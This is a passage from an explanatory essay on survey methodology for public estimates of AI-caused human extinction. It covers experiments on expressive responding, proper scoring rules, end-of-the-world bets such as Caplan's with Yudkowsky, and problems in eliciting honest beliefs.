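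We can conclude much less if a respondent says 20% every time, because attitudes can be stable too. The most stable answers in Converse's panel were about party loyalty, which is an attitude, and they were far more stable than people's views on any of the parties' policies. Freeder and colleagues found that people who knew where the parties stood held stable views mainly when they agreed with their own party, so even a stable policy opinion may reflect party loyalty. A high retest correlation for extinction probabilities would rule out guessing, but people could still be repeating either an estimate or an attitude.

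None of the extinction surveys covered so far put the same probability question to the same members of the public twice, in the same format and without an intervention in between. Such a study would not be expensive. A standing panel such as the Pew Research Center's, which interviews the same Americans repeatedly, could ask people to name likely causes of extinction, then ask for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 with "don't know" as an option, and record their confidence and how they feel about AI. It could repeat the questions after two weeks, when little will have happened, and again after six months. If people who named AI unprompted gave steady numbers and the others did not, Converse would be largely right about extinction, and the others' answers should not count towards a figure for what the public believes. If both groups gave steady numbers, the next step would be to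 check whether people whose feelings about AI had changed between interviews had also changed their probabilities.

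## Experiments that reward or request accurate answers

A respondent who gives a 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction in every interview may believe that figure or may be expressing a dislike of AI. To find out which, researchers can give respondents a reason to be accurate, or remove a reason to exaggerate, and see whether their answers change. Political scientists have run experiments like this for two decades, nearly always to learn whether Democrats and Republicans believe what they tell pollsters.

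### Misreporting and congenial inference

Bullock and Lenz (2019), in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, imagine a Republican who says that unemployment rose under Barack Obama, when it fell. He may know that it fell and be misreporting, or he may have recalled mostly bad news from Obama's years, which is congenial inference. He may also have no wish to flatter his side, but guess that unemployment rose because he thinks Republicans generally run the economy better.

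Suppose a man who detests AI companies puts the chance of extinction at 40%. If he privately thinks it is 2%, he presumably uses the 2% when he makes his own plans, so getting him to admit it improves the poll. But he may have arrived at 40% because he was angry and only alarming stories came to mind. The same anger may well affect his vote on a law about AI, so 40% could be the judgment he uses. A pollster who got him to think more evenly would get a fairer estimate, but perhaps one that describes the judgment he acts on less accurately.

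### How much of the gap between the parties disappears

In a typical experiment, everyone answers the same factual questions, but a randomly chosen half first receives a treatment, such as an offer of money for correct answers. The researchers then compare the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers in the two halves. Matthew Graham, a political scientist at Temple University, pooled the raw data from 44 American studies in 25 articles and preprints, with about 71,000 respondents. On average, the parties differed by about 19% of the answer scale without treatment and about 14% with it.

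The gap between the two parties was not large to begin with, and the treatment reduced it by about a quarter. The parties usually gave high answers to the same questions, and their average answers across 242 questions correlated at 0.81 without treatment and 0.86 with it.

| Technique | Evidence | Average cut in the gap | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for correct answers | 23 treatments | About 6 points, a third of the gap | People may look answers up, guess what the researcher wants, or think harder |
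| Request or pledge to be honest | 9 studies | About 2 points | Easy to ignore |
| Asking the "unasked question" first | 12 studies | About 2 points | Works only if it is the question people want to answer |
| List experiment | A handful of studies | No clear effect | Very imprecise |
| Claims nobody could sincerely believe | 2 studies of one controversy | Clear evidence of misreporting | Such claims are rare |

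Both explanations imply that answers should change most among strong partisans, who care more about their side, and educated people, who know better which answer helps it. Graham found little sign of either pattern. Some misreporting certainly happens, but the pooled results don't show how much of the quarter it accounts for.

### Paying for correct answers

Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna paid people $1 or $2 for each correct answer to questions about the economy, such as the share of Americans living in poverty. They measured bias as the share of errors that favored a person's own party minus the share that favored the other party. Payment cut this bias from 12% to 6%. In two experiments by John Bullock and three colleagues, payment cut the gap between the parties' answers from 12% to 5% of the scale in one and from 15% to 6% in the other.

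Bullock's team also paid some people for correct answers and a smaller amount for saying they didn't know. The partisan gap fell below 3%, and about half of the answers were "don't know", compared with 15% when that option earned nothing. Many people who had seemed to hold a partisan belief evidently didn't know the answer and had favored their own side.

Malka and Adelman, in *Expressive Survey Responding*, think that other scholars and journalists have made too much of these results. The early experiments used questions that few people argue about, so the gaps were small even without payment. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar later paid for answers to fiercely disputed questions, such as whether millions of people voted illegally in 2016. Most of the gaps were between 30 and 50 points, and payment reduced them by about a third. On questions about COVID-19, paying 25 cents or a dollar per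 answer made no difference. Another team paid people in April 2020 to forecast that month's confirmed cases, and this did not shrink the gap either.

A pandemic is the closest thing in this literature to a threat to human survival, so these results give some reason to think that people mean what they say about extinction. It isn't a strong reason, because people were reading about COVID-19 every day, while many of them have hardly thought about AI wiping out humanity.

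Paying people for accurate answers can also change their answers for reasons other than honesty, since they may look the answer up or say what they think the researcher believes. *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie* (Graham and Yair, 2022) avoided both problems by asking about the future. In July 2021, some of Donald Trump's supporters expected him to return to the presidency by the end of August. Among Republicans who were simply asked, 14.9% predicted this. Others chose between two tickets for a $500 draw, one that would win if Trump returned and one that would win if he didn't, and 14.5% chose the ticket for his return. In a similar test in November 2020, the share of Republicans who expected Trump to stay in office fell from 26.6% to 20.9% when money was at stake, which suggests that about a fifth of those who predicted it didn't believe it.

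The most serious weakness is that payment makes people think harder as well as answer more honestly. It therefore discourages both misreporting and congenial inference, as Bullock and Lenz point out, so a smaller gap doesn't show which one declined. Accuracy offers a partial check, because people who knew the right answers but misreported them should give more correct answers when paid to. Prior and his colleagues found this increase in one of their two studies but not the other.

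### Inflation forecasts around the 2024 election

Payment had its largest effect in a study of inflation forecasts. Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn’t Cheap*, surveyed 1,000 Americans in September 2024, two months before the presidential election, and 1,017 in March 2025, about half of whom had also taken the first survey. Everyone forecast inflation over the coming year. Some people would receive a fixed $4 a year later, while others could earn up to $10 if their forecast came close to the official figure.

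| Forecast of inflation | Democrats: mean | Democrats: median | Republicans: mean | Republicans: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024, no reward for accuracy | 2.1% | 2.0% | 7.3% | 3.0% |
| September 2024, reward | 0.2% | 1.9% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| March 2025, no reward | 14.9% | 5.0% | −1.6% | 1.8% |
| March 2025, reward | 6.3% | 4.0% | −0.6% | 2.0% |

Democrats and Republicans each forecast higher inflation when the other party held the White House. Rholes and Wabitsch compared the two parties' full sets of answers, not just their averages, using the Wasserstein distance. For groups of equal size, this measure sorts each group's answers from lowest to highest, pairs them in that order, and averages the gaps. The reward cut the distance by roughly 70%, from 8.6 to 2.2 percentage points in September and from 18.2 to 6.1 in March.

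They conclude that most of the disagreement was cheap talk, meaning answers that people give because they lose nothing by giving a false one. The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because someone who stands to earn $10 has a reason to think as well as to be honest, and most people who think about inflation for a minute will settle on an ordinary figure.

The money seems to have mainly removed extreme answers, because it changed the medians much less than the means. In March 2025, the median inflation forecasts of Democrats and Republicans were 3.2 points apart without a reward and 2 points apart with one, while the gap between the means fell from 16.5 points to 6.9. If some of the highest extinction estimates are as careless or exaggerated for effect as the extreme inflation forecasts, they could be raising Rethink Priorities' mean of 26% considerably.

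A few weeks later, Graham ran a similar experiment and got a different result. He recruited over 2,800 Americans and offered a randomly chosen group $2 for correctly predicting the next official figures for economic growth, unemployment and inflation. Dolan (2025) reports in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* that Republicans were 0.44 standard deviations more positive than Democrats without the bonus and 0.38 with it, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The bonus did make people try harder, since they took longer and looked up more information. But when participants wrote down their thoughts before answering, those offered the bonus reasoned much like the others. Graham concluded that Republicans and Democrats really did see the economy differently.

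Both experiments recruited people through Prolific that spring, so the website and the political moment can't explain the contrast. The size of the reward might explain it, as might how far ahead people had to forecast. Graham's respondents predicted figures that would soon appear, while Rholes and Wabitsch asked about a whole year ahead, where people have less to go on and a wild answer is harder to rule out. Both difficulties are much greater for a forecast about 2100.

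### Asking for honesty, and asking another question first

The simplest technique is to ask people to answer honestly. Graham and Yair asked respondents whether Joe Biden had won in 2020 only because of voter fraud, and told some of them to answer "regardless of how you feel about the people and events" in the question. Others read a stronger version, which added that people sometimes choose answers they don't believe because they want to say something good or bad about those involved. On a scale where 100 means "definitely due to voter fraud", Republicans averaged 40. The plain request lowered this by half a point and the stronger one raised it by two points, and both changes were well within the range expected by chance.

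A request for accurate answers gives people no incentive to look up an answer or guess what the researcher thinks. It may also do little to stop people who enjoy exaggerating. But in one of Prior's studies, a request reduced bias as much as a $2 payment did, so the average effect of two points doesn't prove that requests are always weak.

Other researchers try to prevent response substitution by letting people express their feelings first. Omer Yair and Gregory Huber tested this on ratings of attractiveness. Democrats rated Republicans as less attractive, but this bias halved when respondents had another way to express their partisanship.

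In *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, Graham and Yair used the technique in four surveys in the United States and Israel, with 10,614 respondents. They asked people to classify statements such as "Abortions should be legal in most cases" as fact or opinion. People tend to call a statement a fact if they agree with it. When respondents could first say whether they agreed, or whether the statement was accurate, the gap between political opponents' classifications shrank. Graham and Yair estimate that expressive responding had inflated the gap by 50–60% in the United States and about 30% in Israel.

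The respondents did not become more accurate, though. Some had known the right answer and hidden it, while others had been right only because the answer suited their side. Similarly, letting people complain about AI companies might remove the effect of anger on their estimates of extinction risk without making those estimates more accurate.

The same technique did not make Republicans less likely to blame fraud when asked about Biden's victory. Before answering that question, some people could say how much fraud there had been, and others could say whether electing Biden was the wrong decision for the country. Either Republicans believed that fraud explained the result, or neither extra question was the one they wanted to answer. In Graham's pooled data, only one of the five articles that used this technique shows a consistent effect. Tourangeau and his co-authors observed that an extra question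 can also change how people understand the next one.

### Lists and photographs

A list experiment hides each person's answer by asking only how many statements they agree with. Graham and Yair showed some respondents four statements about the 2020 election, such as "I voted in the election", and showed others the same four plus the claim that Biden won only because of fraud. People agreed with an average of 1.17 statements on the short list and 1.46 on the long one, which implies that about 28% agreed with the fraud claim.

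Among Republicans, estimated agreement was 52.7% with the list and 55.0% with the direct question. The margin of error on that difference was about plus or minus ten points, even with over 2,000 Republicans surveyed. A null result can also occur when two groups cancel out, for example people who stop expressing a belief to support their side when they can answer privately, and people who admit to an embarrassing belief only in private.

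These results, together with the requests and the questions asked first, are good evidence that Republicans who blamed fraud were sincere. CCPP's *Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share?* describes an eight-wave panel from the same election that supports a similar conclusion. But only about half of the people who blamed fraud were confident of it, and the rest thought it more likely than not.

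The clearest evidence of deliberate misreporting comes from the inauguration photographs that Hannon cites, where about 15% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats said the smaller crowd was the larger one. Schaffner and Luks (2017), in *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, also asked a separate group which picture came from which inauguration, and 41% of Trump voters answered wrongly, compared with 8% of Hillary Clinton's voters and 21% of people who hadn't voted. Those errors include honest guesses by people who had never seen the pictures, and a pollster who had asked only that question could not have separated them from answers meant to show support for Trump.

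FORRT's *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?* records one later replication, which found the same effect, but smaller. Even in the original study, about 85% of Trump voters picked the larger crowd.

### When the insincere answer is the useful one

Malka and Adelman also question whether more honest answers always predict behavior better. In Bullock's experiments, people's factual answers predicted their votes better when they were not paid for accuracy. The loyalty that leads someone to exaggerate in a survey also affects how they vote, and voters are not paid for accuracy either.

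An experiment by Andrea Robbett and Peter Matthews supports this. Some people answered political questions alone and were paid for correct answers, while others voted in a group and were paid only if the majority was right. The parties' answers differed by about 5 points when people decided alone and by about 13 when they voted. An individual voter rarely changes the result, so she loses almost no money by giving the answer that favors her party.

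Answering an extinction poll is more like voting than making an individual decision. If some respondents exaggerate, their answers may still help to predict how they would vote on a ban on advanced AI, but those answers don't express their beliefs about the risk. If a man thinks the chance of extinction is 2% but says 40% and votes as if it were 40%, reporting his answer as his estimate overstates his belief by a factor of 20.

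### A version for extinction from AI

No published experiment appears to have used any of these techniques on the public's estimates of extinction from AI. *Hidden Topics* (2026) applies list experiments to AI, but its respondents are language models. Researchers cannot pay people for the correct answer, because nobody would be alive to collect the money after an extinction, and there is no equivalent of the photographs. Researchers could already use honesty requests, lists and the unasked question.

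For extinction, however, the gap between people who like AI and people who dislike it would be more informative than the gap between the parties. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to investigate why AI has not become a strongly polarising issue. That may be changing, as *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which beliefs about AI's economic effects tended to follow existing political divides in North America.

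Researchers would have to measure that liking in a separate survey a few weeks earlier. If they asked about it just before the extinction question, everyone would have had a chance to complain, and there would be no comparison group. In the second survey, they could randomly divide people into five groups.

| Group | Before giving a probability, people… | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poll | do nothing | Shows what a pollster would normally find |
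| Unasked question | rate AI companies, then AI in general, from very bad to very good | Gives them another place for their feelings |
| Announcement | read that questions about AI companies will come later | Makes complaining now unnecessary, with less of a reminder of what angers them |
| Filler | rate airlines, then air travel in general | Shows the effect of answering any two questions first |
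| Honesty request | read a request to set aside their feelings about AI and its makers | Discourages deliberate exaggeration |

Everyone would then answer the same question: "Taking everything into account, including how AI companies behave, what is the percentage chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100?" Mentioning companies should keep people who have just rated them from ignoring the companies' behavior when they answer. It may also raise estimates a little in every group, but that wouldn't spoil the comparison.

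Suppose that in the ordinary group, people who dislike AI give an average of 40% and people who like it give 12%. If rating the companies first lowers the 40% to 30% but doesn't change the 12%, and the filler questions have no such effect, then at least 10 of the 28 points between the two averages probably came from people using their answers to complain. If both averages fall by five points, the gap stays the same, and the extra questions more likely changed how everyone understood the task. If neither average changes, people may have answered sincerely, or they may have wanted to express something the researchers didn't think to ask about.

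Taking the party experiments as a rough guide, a treatment that removed a quarter of the gap here would remove seven points. Even if the gap shrank only because people who dislike AI gave lower answers, the overall mean would fall only from 26% to 22.5%. Expressive responding would have to be far more common than it usually is in politics to explain why the mean is so far above the most common answer of about 1%.

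A small survey couldn't detect an effect like this. If answers have a standard deviation of 28 points, researchers would need about 2,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point cut in the gap. For a two-point cut, the average for an unasked question, they would need about 12,000. They would need fewer people if they also collected everyone's probability in the first survey, because they could then measure how much each person's answer changed.

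A list experiment would be cruder, because it can only measure how many people accept a statement. Researchers could add "AI will probably wipe out humanity by 2100" to a list of harmless statements and compare the result with answers to a direct question. That would test whether people who give high probabilities believe what they say, but not whether someone who says 20% really thinks 5%.

The question that polls leave out must also suit people who give low probabilities. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analysed people's reasons for rejecting the industry statement on extinction risk. Only 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and some of those people thought AI posed other dangers. Many argued that other threats were more imminent. Someone with that view might answer 0% to mean "worry about something else" if a poll asks only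 for a probability. If the poll also asked how urgent AI is compared with other problems, she could express that view there, and might then give a higher probability.

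## Why extinction forecasts cannot be scored, and what bets can show

When researchers offered Americans money for accurate answers about inflation or unemployment, they could wait for the official figure before paying. Organisers of forecasting tournaments similarly score probabilities with a formula that compares each forecast with what happened. Such a formula cannot score forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be left to apply it if extinction happened. A bet in which one side pays in advance avoids part of this problem, but people have many reasons to accept or refuse a bet besides what they believe.

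### How a scoring rule rewards honesty

A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a person expects to earn most by reporting their true probability. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, give the two best-known rules in terms of *f*, the probability that a forecaster gave to whichever outcome occurred:

Brier score = 2 × (1 − *f*)², and logarithmic score = ln(*f*).

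The Brier score runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. The logarithmic score is 0 at best and has no lower limit.

Suppose a woman thinks the chance of a flood is *p* but says *q*. Her Brier penalty is 2(1 − *q*)² if the flood comes and 2*q*² if it doesn't, so she expects a penalty of

2[*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²] = 2(*q* − *p*)² + 2*p*(1 − *p*).

Her answer doesn't affect the last term, and the term before it is zero only if *q* = *p*, so she gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting what she believes. If she believes 5% and says 20%, her expected penalty rises by 0.045. Without the squares, the penalty would be the distance between her answer and the outcome. Her expected penalty would then be *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*), and anyone who thought a flood less likely than not would do best by saying 0%.

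The logarithmic rule also rewards honesty, and it distinguishes much better between small probabilities. If a flood comes after one forecaster said 1 in 1,000 and another said 1 in a million, their Brier penalties are 1.996 and 1.999996, but their logarithmic scores are −6.9 and −13.8. A forecaster who said 0% scores minus infinity, which no later forecasts can offset. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the logarithmic rule for extinction tournaments for this reason. In the 2018 survey, a third of Mechanical Turk workers put the chance of extinction in the next 50 years at 0%, and they would have risked that penalty.

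Some scholars argue against a proper rule because they think underestimating a threat to humanity is a far worse mistake than overestimating it, and that the formula should penalize it more. Karger and colleagues object that this would distort the forecasts, and that policymakers should weigh the two mistakes after they have seen honest numbers. They also predict that people who consider the danger imminent will be the most willing to overestimate it and to insist that the high figure is their true belief. This is an untested hypothesis, but if it is right, the public aren't the only ones who knowingly exaggerate.

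### Nobody to pay, and little to learn

Suppose a pollster asks for the chance of extinction by 2100 and promises to pay, in 2100, $10 minus $5 for each point of Brier penalty. A respondent who says *q* will receive 10 − 10*q*² dollars if humanity survives and nothing if it doesn't. If he thinks the chance of extinction is *p*, he expects (1 − *p*)(10 − 10*q*²) dollars, which is largest when *q* is zero, whatever he believes. Even someone who is 90% sure of extinction should say 0%. The formula that rewarded honest answers about floods now rewards everyone for denying the risk of extinction. Switching to the logarithmic rule doesn't help, because its infinite penalty for saying 0% would apply only after extinction, when nobody would be left to impose it.

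Even a respondent who ignored this would have little financial reason to prefer one answer to another. The graduates surveyed in 2022 gave 5% when asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million when asked for odds. If humanity survives, the first answer would earn two and a half cents less than the second. At an interest rate of 2% above inflation, that difference, paid in 2100, is worth about half a cent today, and a respondent who is 30 now would have to live to 104 to collect it.

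The delay also makes the scores useless for policy because, as Karger and colleagues point out, they may arrive too late for the world to act. They suggest building a chain of questions that begins with one people can check soon. In their example, the first question is whether AI scores above 70% on a programming test by 2030, a later one is whether the world economy is growing by more than 15% a year by 2045, and the last is whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. Organisers can score the first question, but doing well on it shows skill at predicting programming tests, and the last question remains as hard to score as before. Karger and colleagues also suggest scoring forecasters against one another's answers instead of against the outcome.

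Suppose somebody in 2101 compares the graduates' two answers. The first, 5%, implied a 95% chance of survival, and the second, 1 in 15 million, implied a chance of almost 100%. Survival therefore favours the second answer by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05. Someone who had found the two answers equally credible would now give the second a 51% chance of being the better forecast. Extinction would have favoured the first by a factor of 750,000, but nobody would be left to compare them. For the evidence to favour the lower answers by a factor of 20, humanity would have to survive 59 separate dangers on which forecasters had disagreed in this way.

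Survival is stronger evidence against high forecasts of extinction than against low ones. If humanity survives to 2030, that would count against a forecast of a 50% chance of extinction by that date by a factor of two, relative to a forecast of zero. For an answer of 83%, the factor would be nearly six. Survival can therefore discredit the most alarming short-range forecasts, but not the far more common answers of a few per cent by the end of the century.

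Extinction forecasts also have a selection problem, because people can only score them in a world that survived. Imagine 100 planets, each with a 5% chance of extinction this century. On every planet one forecaster says 5% and another says 0%, and five of the planets die out. On the 95 that remain, the forecaster who said 0% has a penalty of zero, while the one who was right about the risk has a penalty of 0.005. Over all 100 planets the accurate forecaster does better, with an average penalty of 0.095 against 0.1, but only because of the five dead planets, where nobody can report a score. Any ranking of extinction forecasters on Earth would therefore always put the people who said zero at the top, however dangerous the century had been.

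### Paying the pessimist first

Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect winnings afterwards, but can be paid in advance. In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who fears that it will kill everyone. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). Caplan wins if any biological humans are on the Earth's surface on that date.

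To find the belief at which such a bet is fair, let *X* be the sum paid now, *R* the repayment, *r* the yearly interest rate after inflation, *T* the number of years, and *p* the pessimist's probability that the world will end first. The repayment costs the pessimist (1 − *p*)*R* ÷ (1 + *r*)*ᵀ* in today's money, on average. Setting this equal to *X* gives the break-even probability:

*p** = 1 − *X*(1 + *r*)*ᵀ* ÷ *R*.

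At 2% interest, $100 grows to about $129 in 13 years, so the break-even probability of extinction in the 2017 bet is 1 − 129/200, or about 35%. If Yudkowsky's probability was above that and Caplan's was below it, both could expect to gain.

Nine years later, Caplan announced a second bet with the same deadline (*Another End-of-the-World Bet*, 2026). He paid Greg Colbourn $250 and will receive $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here. The table gives the break-even probability for both bets, assuming the second lasts three and a half years.

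| Interest rate after inflation | 2017 bet | 2026 bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 43% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 40% |
| 10% | Below 0% | 30% |

The 2017 column covers such a wide range that the interest rate matters as much as anyone's view of AI. Caplan wrote that he saw the bet mainly as one that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which he could have doubled his money without Yudkowsky. The later bet is a better test, because interest has less time to build up.

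A bet also shows only whether a person's probability is above or below a threshold. Caplan's payment is consistent with any probability below 35%, so someone who thought the chance was 30% could have made it, as could someone who thought it was 1 in 30 million. In theory, a menu of loans would give an exact figure. Suppose a woman who states a probability of *q* receives 100(*q* − *q*²/2) dollars today and owes 100*q* dollars plus interest if humanity survives. If she believes the probability is *p*, her expected gain is 100(*pq* − *q*²/2), which is greatest at *q* = *p*. If she believes the chance is 20%, she should take $18 now and owe $20. If she claimed 50%, she would receive $37.50 and owe $50, and would expect to lose $2.50.

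This is a proper scoring rule that pays before the end of the world, but it offers almost nothing to people who think the risk is small. Someone who believes the risk is 1% has an expected gain of half a cent from reporting it honestly.

People who disagree about AI's economic effects can bet without such arrangements, because both sides expect to be around to settle. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a bet on whether US output per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will, and the economist Benjamin Moll and one other staked $240,000 that it won't. MacAskill's side breaks even if the probability of such growth is 20%. But these odds still cover only futures in which somebody can pay. Someone who expected extinction shortly after explosive growth would have less reason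 to take MacAskill's side than someone who expected the growth to bring lasting wealth.

### A bet as a public statement

The 2017 bet does not show that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom by 2030 above 35%. In a comment below the announcement, he explained that in 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one on a Go match between a computer and a champion and one on the US presidential election. Caplan kept winning his bets, so Yudkowsky asked him to bet on the survival of the world, as a half-joking way to use that winning streak. He stressed that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". The terms also required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world not to be destroyed.

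The economist Scott Sumner asked in the same discussion how the arrangement differed from any other loan, since the end of the world would cancel his mortgage too. He answered that the money hardly mattered and that the point was for two well-known people to go on record. If so, the bet resembles a poll answer, except that it costs something to give.

If Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 from a bank at 2% above inflation, he would have owed $129 in 2030 instead of $200, a saving of $71. Extinction would have wiped out either debt, so the loan was the better deal however likely he thought extinction was. Spending $100 of his own savings would also have left him only $129 worse off in 2030. The break-even figure of 35% therefore applies only to a pessimist who can't raise money more cheaply. Anyone else who accepts must want something besides the cash, such as publicity. An extra $71 is a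 low price for an announcement that people still discuss nine years later.

Caplan extends the comparison with loans by noting that he has never met a believer in AI doom who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years. He thinks they would if they took their own view seriously. This is a fair challenge to someone who is nearly certain that the end will come soon, but it is much weaker against someone who puts the chance at 20% by 2040. She sees an 80% chance that she will have to face the debt, and most lenders will want monthly payments long before 2040. It is also not obvious that spending more would console her.

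Yglesias (2026) reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that the economist Tyler Cowen has been making a similar demand for predictions that people can invest in. Yglesias says the investment advice he has received from people worried about AI safety was mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. That advice doesn't reveal a probability of extinction, because it makes sense for anyone who expects AI to become very powerful. Even if they also expect AI to kill them, the shares can pay off in the meantime.

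### A doomsday with a date

A much cleaner test was possible in 2011, when the American preacher Harold Camping and his radio network, Family Radio, announced that the end would come on 21 May. Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (*The economics of faith*, 2016) offered some of his followers a choice between a small sum before that date and a larger one after it. They made the same offer to a comparison group of Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ to return but hadn't accepted Camping's date. The experiment had only a few dozen participants in all.

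Nearly all of the followers preferred $5 immediately to any later payment offered, up to $500. The Adventists were generally willing to wait for a few extra dollars. Ordinary impatience and doubts about whether the researchers would pay can't easily explain such a large difference, because they should have affected both groups.

If we ignore interest over so short a period, the break-even formula implies that a follower who turned down $500 later for $5 now should have put the chance of the end at no less than 1 − 5/500, or 99%. Even a follower who would normally have wanted $20 in a few weeks in place of $5 now must have been at least 96% sure. Augenblick and colleagues describe the beliefs as extreme and sincere, and found that raising the later payment made no difference to the followers.

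The experiment is good evidence that people who predict the end of the world can mean it literally. Followers with private doubts might have refused the money to profess their faith, but one who secretly gave the prophecy a 50% chance would have given up $245 on average by choosing $5 over $500. Some people would pay that much to stay loyal in front of a researcher, or to avoid admitting the doubt to themselves, but it is hard to believe that nearly everyone would. A pollster therefore can't assume that a startling answer is only an expression of feeling.

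The study of Camping's followers is weaker evidence about people who answer polls on AI. The followers had joined a movement built around one prediction and were almost certain of it. The typical respondent in Rethink Priorities' June 2023 poll gave extinction from AI a probability of only 15%, perhaps without having considered the question before. Researchers could also offer the followers one payment before the day they expected money to become worthless and one after it, which they can't do for extinction from AI because it has no known date.

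When people don't expect extinction on a particular date, the effect on their choices becomes very small. Someone who spreads a 15% risk evenly over the years to 2100 should want about 0.2 percentage points more interest a year to wait for her money. If she thinks the risk is 2%, she should want 0.03 points more. Few people know their own patience that precisely, so an experimenter who offered them money now or later could not tell the two beliefs apart.

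### Other reasons to take the money or refuse it

People can accept a bet on extinction because they are impatient or need cash, even if they don't expect extinction. Someone who would pay 10% interest above inflation to have cash today should accept Caplan's 2017 terms even if they are certain that humanity will survive. So should someone who is willing to wait for money but has an overdue bill and can't get a bank loan. If poorer people accepted such bets more often, a researcher could wrongly conclude that poverty makes people expect extinction.

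The person who pays first also has to trust the other to repay. At 2% interest, Caplan needed to be at least 65% sure that Yudkowsky or his heirs would repay him if the world survived. One reader of the announcement thought the risk that either side would forget or not bother to settle mattered more than the risk of extinction. Another suspected that Yudkowsky's ability to repay depended on his devotion to the cause. In a survey the problem would be worse, because the borrower would be a stranger. A respondent who took money from a pollster and owed a repayment in 2100 could safely assume that nobody would collect it, and would do best to choose the largest loan offered.

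Some people don't want to bet on human extinction. A reader who disagreed with Yudkowsky commented under Caplan's post that he probably wouldn't take the pessimist's side even after AI had killed its first million people, because it would be too depressing. We can't infer from such a refusal how likely he thinks extinction is. Other people object to all gambling, and they may well think about the end of the world differently from the rest of the public.

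A further difficulty is that people, as Karger and colleagues note, tend to give too much weight to a tiny chance when a question draws attention to it, and too little or none when nothing does. A poll about extinction draws attention to the danger, while a choice between $100 now and $200 in 2030 draws attention to the money. The same woman could be sincere both when she tells the pollster 5% and when she turns down a bet that would be favourable even at 3%, because by then she is thinking about inflation.

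### When explaining the rule makes answers worse

A proper scoring rule may not produce honest answers even when researchers can check the outcome within minutes. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) showed students at the University of Pittsburgh a red urn and a blue urn. They told the students the chance that a random draw had selected the red urn and then asked them to state that chance, so a student who had just read "8 in 10" only needed to say 80%.

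The students could win $8. Under the rule, a student who reported a probability of *q* for red had a 1 − (1 − *q*)² chance of the prize if the urn was red and a 1 − *q*² chance if it was blue. The Brier score uses the same squared errors.

| Reported chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall, if red is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
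| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |

Danz and his co-authors told every student that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning. About 60 students also saw how each possible answer would change their chances of winning, and about 60 did not. Those who saw the details gave a false report 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for the others. When the true chance was not 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%.

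More than half of the false reports in these cases lay between the truth and 50%. One student explained that reporting 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was, and mostly did so. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning reduced false reports to 32.5%, so difficulty with the arithmetic explains only some of them. Some students seem to have wanted insurance against the less likely urn, and the table shows that moving ten points away from the truth lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point.

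For rare disasters, a pull towards 50% raises the reported probability. Suppose a researcher uses this rule to ask about an AI accident that kills 50 people next year, after which participants could still be paid. A man who believes the chance is 1% can report 11% and raise his chance of winning if the accident happens from 2% to 21%, again lowering his overall chance of winning by one percentage point. A payment meant to make him report his belief can therefore lead him to report eleven times that figure.

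The distortion can also change what researchers conclude about groups. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study of why men enter competitions more often than women. Men were more overconfident than women, as in the original study, when participants weren't shown the details of the rule, and this helped to explain who competed. The difference in confidence disappeared when participants saw the details. A study that paid people who like AI and people who dislike it for their forecasts could go wrong in the same way. If the rule drew everyone towards the middle, the two groups' answers would converge, and researchers might wrongly conclude that people's unpaid answers had been insincere.

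The students had no reason to exaggerate, so these results concern confusion and caution rather than attitudes. The problem extends beyond one formula. A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods of measuring beliefs discourage truthful answers. *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (Sun, 2022) found that explaining the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, which uses a random draw to set the terms a person faces, also led to more false reports, because people misunderstood it. People who saw the explanation spent as much time on the task as those who didn't, so laziness wasn't the cause.

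This isn't a reason to drop payments, since Danz and his co-authors cite several earlier studies in which people who could earn money for accuracy gave better answers than people who could not. A researcher who pays for forecasts of smaller disasters would do better to tell people that honesty gives them the best chance of winning and show the formula only to those who ask, as one student out of 60 did in Pittsburgh.

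## Scoring answers against other people's answers

A researcher who asks people for the chance of human extinction can't check their answers against the outcome, but she can immediately compare them with one another. Peer prediction is a family of methods that reward a respondent according to how her answer relates to other people's. Their designers try to set the reward so that respondents do best by answering honestly.

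### Why paying for agreement fails

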